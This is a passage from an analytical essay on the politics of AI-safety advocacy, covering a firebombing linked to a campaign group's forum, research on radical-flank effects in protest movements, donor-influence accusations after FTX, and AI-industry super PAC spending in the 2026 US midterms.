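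Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI answers that frightened people with no peaceful group to join are more likely to act alone. This case doesn't settle the argument, because the suspect allegedly turned to violence despite two years' access to a peaceful group, but he had hardly taken part in it. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is fair, although climate campaigners seldom say that a handful of companies might kill everyone within a few years.

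Much of the sympathy for the attacker came from outside the movement. Transformer found people on Reddit and Instagram joking about the firebomb and asking where to donate bail money, while people who work on AI safety quickly condemned the attack. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, an account of the backlash against AI, describes how someone fired 13 shots into a local politician's home in Indianapolis three days before the attack.

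The Center for AI Safety had faced a milder version of the problem in 2025. It hired John Sherman, now of the AI Risk Network, to make AI risk a subject of ordinary conversation. A little over two weeks later it parted ways with him, after clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories "and burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want the laboratories shut. In June 2026 the center hired Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the share-trading company Robinhood, as head of public engagement (Center for AI Safety, 2026). The center depends on officials' trust, and it chose a safer but probably less exciting messenger.

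No published poll shows whether the firebombing changed support for the campaigners. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults about AI just over a week before the attack, and 54 per cent said they felt cautious and 47 per cent concerned, but no pollster seems to have repeated the question soon afterwards. YouGov's late May poll shows that the attack did not make Americans comfortable with AI, though their view of the people protesting against AI may be quite different. The attack did not stop recruitment, since PauseAI UK grew that September.

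### What a radical wing does to the moderates

The best-known experiments on extreme protest are in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. In six experiments, Americans read about or watched either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The protesters' causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion. People who saw the extreme version supported the movement less in all six experiments and supported its cause less in five. The effect hardly depended on their politics. They thought the tactics immoral and so felt they had less in common with the protesters. The dilemma in the title is that these tactics also bring publicity.

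In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg then tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group whose tactics or demands were either moderate or radical. The moderate group's description never changed, but people supported it more when the second group used radical tactics, because it looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands with ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

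Taken together, these results show that extreme tactics hurt the group that uses them and can help a related group that people see as separate. A British study found the same pattern outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 people before and after for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and gentler group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil came to identify more with Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group, and a UN climate summit at the same time may have raised support for any environmental charity.

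Insulate Britain, which blocked roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, was also unpopular. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab, where several of the Just Stop Oil researchers worked, credits the group with drawing much more attention to insulation. Insulate Britain said its campaign had failed, while moderate groups working on the same issue won policy changes.

Violence against people can do more harm. In May 2016, riots over the eviction of squatters broke out in Barcelona during a survey that asked about 15-M, Spain's anti-austerity movement. In *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (2019), Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before and after the riots. Support for 15-M was 12 percentage points lower afterwards. It barely changed among core supporters and fell mainly among less committed people, whom a treaty campaign would most need.

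A radical wing is therefore most likely to help when the public already knows a moderate group well enough to tell it apart, and when the radicals disrupt things without hurting anyone. The first condition is hard for AI campaigners to meet. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for 50 years, but most Americans could not name an AI safety group, and the two in the news after the firebombing had similar names, PauseAI and Stop AI. Leicht's worry that shared donors make moderates and radicals harder to tell apart also applies. The Future of Life Institute, which also lobbies Congress, is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman.

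PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking, Stop AI's removal of its founders and the Center for AI Safety's break with Sherman all make it clearer what each group won't accept. On this evidence, that is the right response. But experiments on the public can't show how officials will react. A minister's adviser who meets the wrong group risks a bad headline, and may find it easier to refuse to meet any of them.

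### FTX, the fellows and the charge of serving the companies

Insiders suffered their first scandal in November 2022, the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism, the movement that had paid for much early work on AI safety. His charitable fund had committed about $160 million to various causes that year. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later investigated $6.5 million that it had paid to the Center for AI Safety.

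The AI safety field lost money and was embarrassed when FTX collapsed, but it kept most of its access to officials and company heads. Six months later, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, which FTX had funded, and within a year Sunak had held the Bletchley summit. ChatGPT made officials want advice on AI just as the advisers' most prominent donor was disgraced, so nobody can say how much more access the advisers would have had without the scandal.

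In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal departments. That December he reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. The arrangement was legal, and other foundations and industries also fund congressional fellows, but voters did not know about it, so it was easy to describe as a plot. The Philadelphia Inquirer estimates that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take AI risk seriously, which produced people to work in laboratories, think tanks and the federal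 government.

Critics also said that talk of catastrophe suited the largest companies, because only they could afford to comply with strict rules. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared AI regulation to the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported for profit. In his view the safety advocates were the Baptists and some chief executives were the bootleggers. The comparison was somewhat plausible while company heads were signing warnings and meeting prime ministers, but it became less so in 2024, when the largest companies fought SB 1047 and the safety groups supported it.

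The reports did little immediate damage to access. Biden signed his executive order on AI 17 days after the first report, and in April 2024 the government made Paul Christiano, a leading figure in the same circles, head of safety at its AI Safety Institute. The advocates lost more under Trump. In February 2025 Axios (2025) reported planned cuts at the institute's parent agency, and the offices of four senators who had led the Senate's bipartisan work on AI declined to comment.

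The advocates then regained access faster than they regained their reputation. The government still wanted people who understood dangerous models, whatever it thought of their donors. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the institute's successor, then replaced him while he was still completing his paperwork. An official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. By May, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the White House's attitude, and the same office had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. The center has since set up a security institute and hired a former acting Commerce Secretary to help run it.

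### The industry's money in the midterms

The network of industry funds that launched in 2025, Leading the Future, is made up of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI are among its main backers. It wants light federal rules that would override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, backs candidates who want stricter rules. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

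| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The win counts make the industry look stronger than it was, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Its clearest success was the June primary for a New York congressional seat, where Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher even though the safety side spent almost twice as much as the industry.

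Leading the Future's victory then prompted protests from OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. In October the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the industry's funds changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Only 5 per cent of the funds' direct spending went to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

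When the network took risks in November, it mostly lost. Groups linked to it spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Some of the winners it backed may not help it much either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

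Candidates who campaigned against the industry did well. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both beat Republican incumbents after appealing to voters' unease about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits opposition to data centres with helping shape key races. But Democrats won almost everywhere, including in places where AI was hardly an issue. To measure how much the issue helped, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats in similar seats who didn't.

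Some of the new members know the subject well. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. These results are not a mandate for a treaty, since the winning arguments were mostly about electricity, jobs and billionaires. The industry also needs less from Congress than the campaigners do, since 41 friendly senators can block a bill. Leading the Future had $34 million left in late October and says it will spend again in 2028.

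Public First's money makes it easier to repeat the old charge that insiders serve a company. A reasonable defence is that Anthropic would have to obey the rules that Public First's candidates support, but the company may also expect those rules to hurt its rivals more.

### Which damage lasts longer

So far the accusation about donors has lasted longer than the accusation of violence. Politico published its story in 2023, and David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" largely repeated it two years later. The accusation survives because the funding continues, and opponents can repeat it whenever an adviser with ties to the donors gets a job. By contrast, five months after the firebombing, PauseAI was growing quickly and legislators in two countries were introducing bills to ban superintelligence. An accusation can also last without doing much damage. Reagan's claim that foreign agents had helped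 to start the freeze movement left some doubt behind but did not stop the marches.

That comparison rests on one attack in which nobody was hurt. If someone who had posted on a campaign group's server killed an AI executive, the group might not recover, and politicians who had signed its statements would probably want their names removed. Insiders would also suffer, since few officials would check which safety organisation the killer had followed. The public campaign therefore faces a rarer but much larger risk, which better moderation can only partly reduce.

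Both sides' positions improved mainly because of outside events, not their own efforts. Advisers regained access because Mythos frightened the government, and PauseAI gained members because Jacob Coxon resigned and AI agents attacked companies.

Pollsters could learn more by regularly asking about the campaign groups by name, as well as about AI. Researchers could repeat Simpson's experiment with AI groups, telling some participants that a suspect in an attack had once posted in the radical group's forum and others that he had posted in the moderate group's. Meeting diaries would help measure changes in access. ControlAI's list of politicians who signed after a briefing runs past 10 April, so ControlAI could use the briefing dates to compare its signing rate in the weeks before and after the firebombing.
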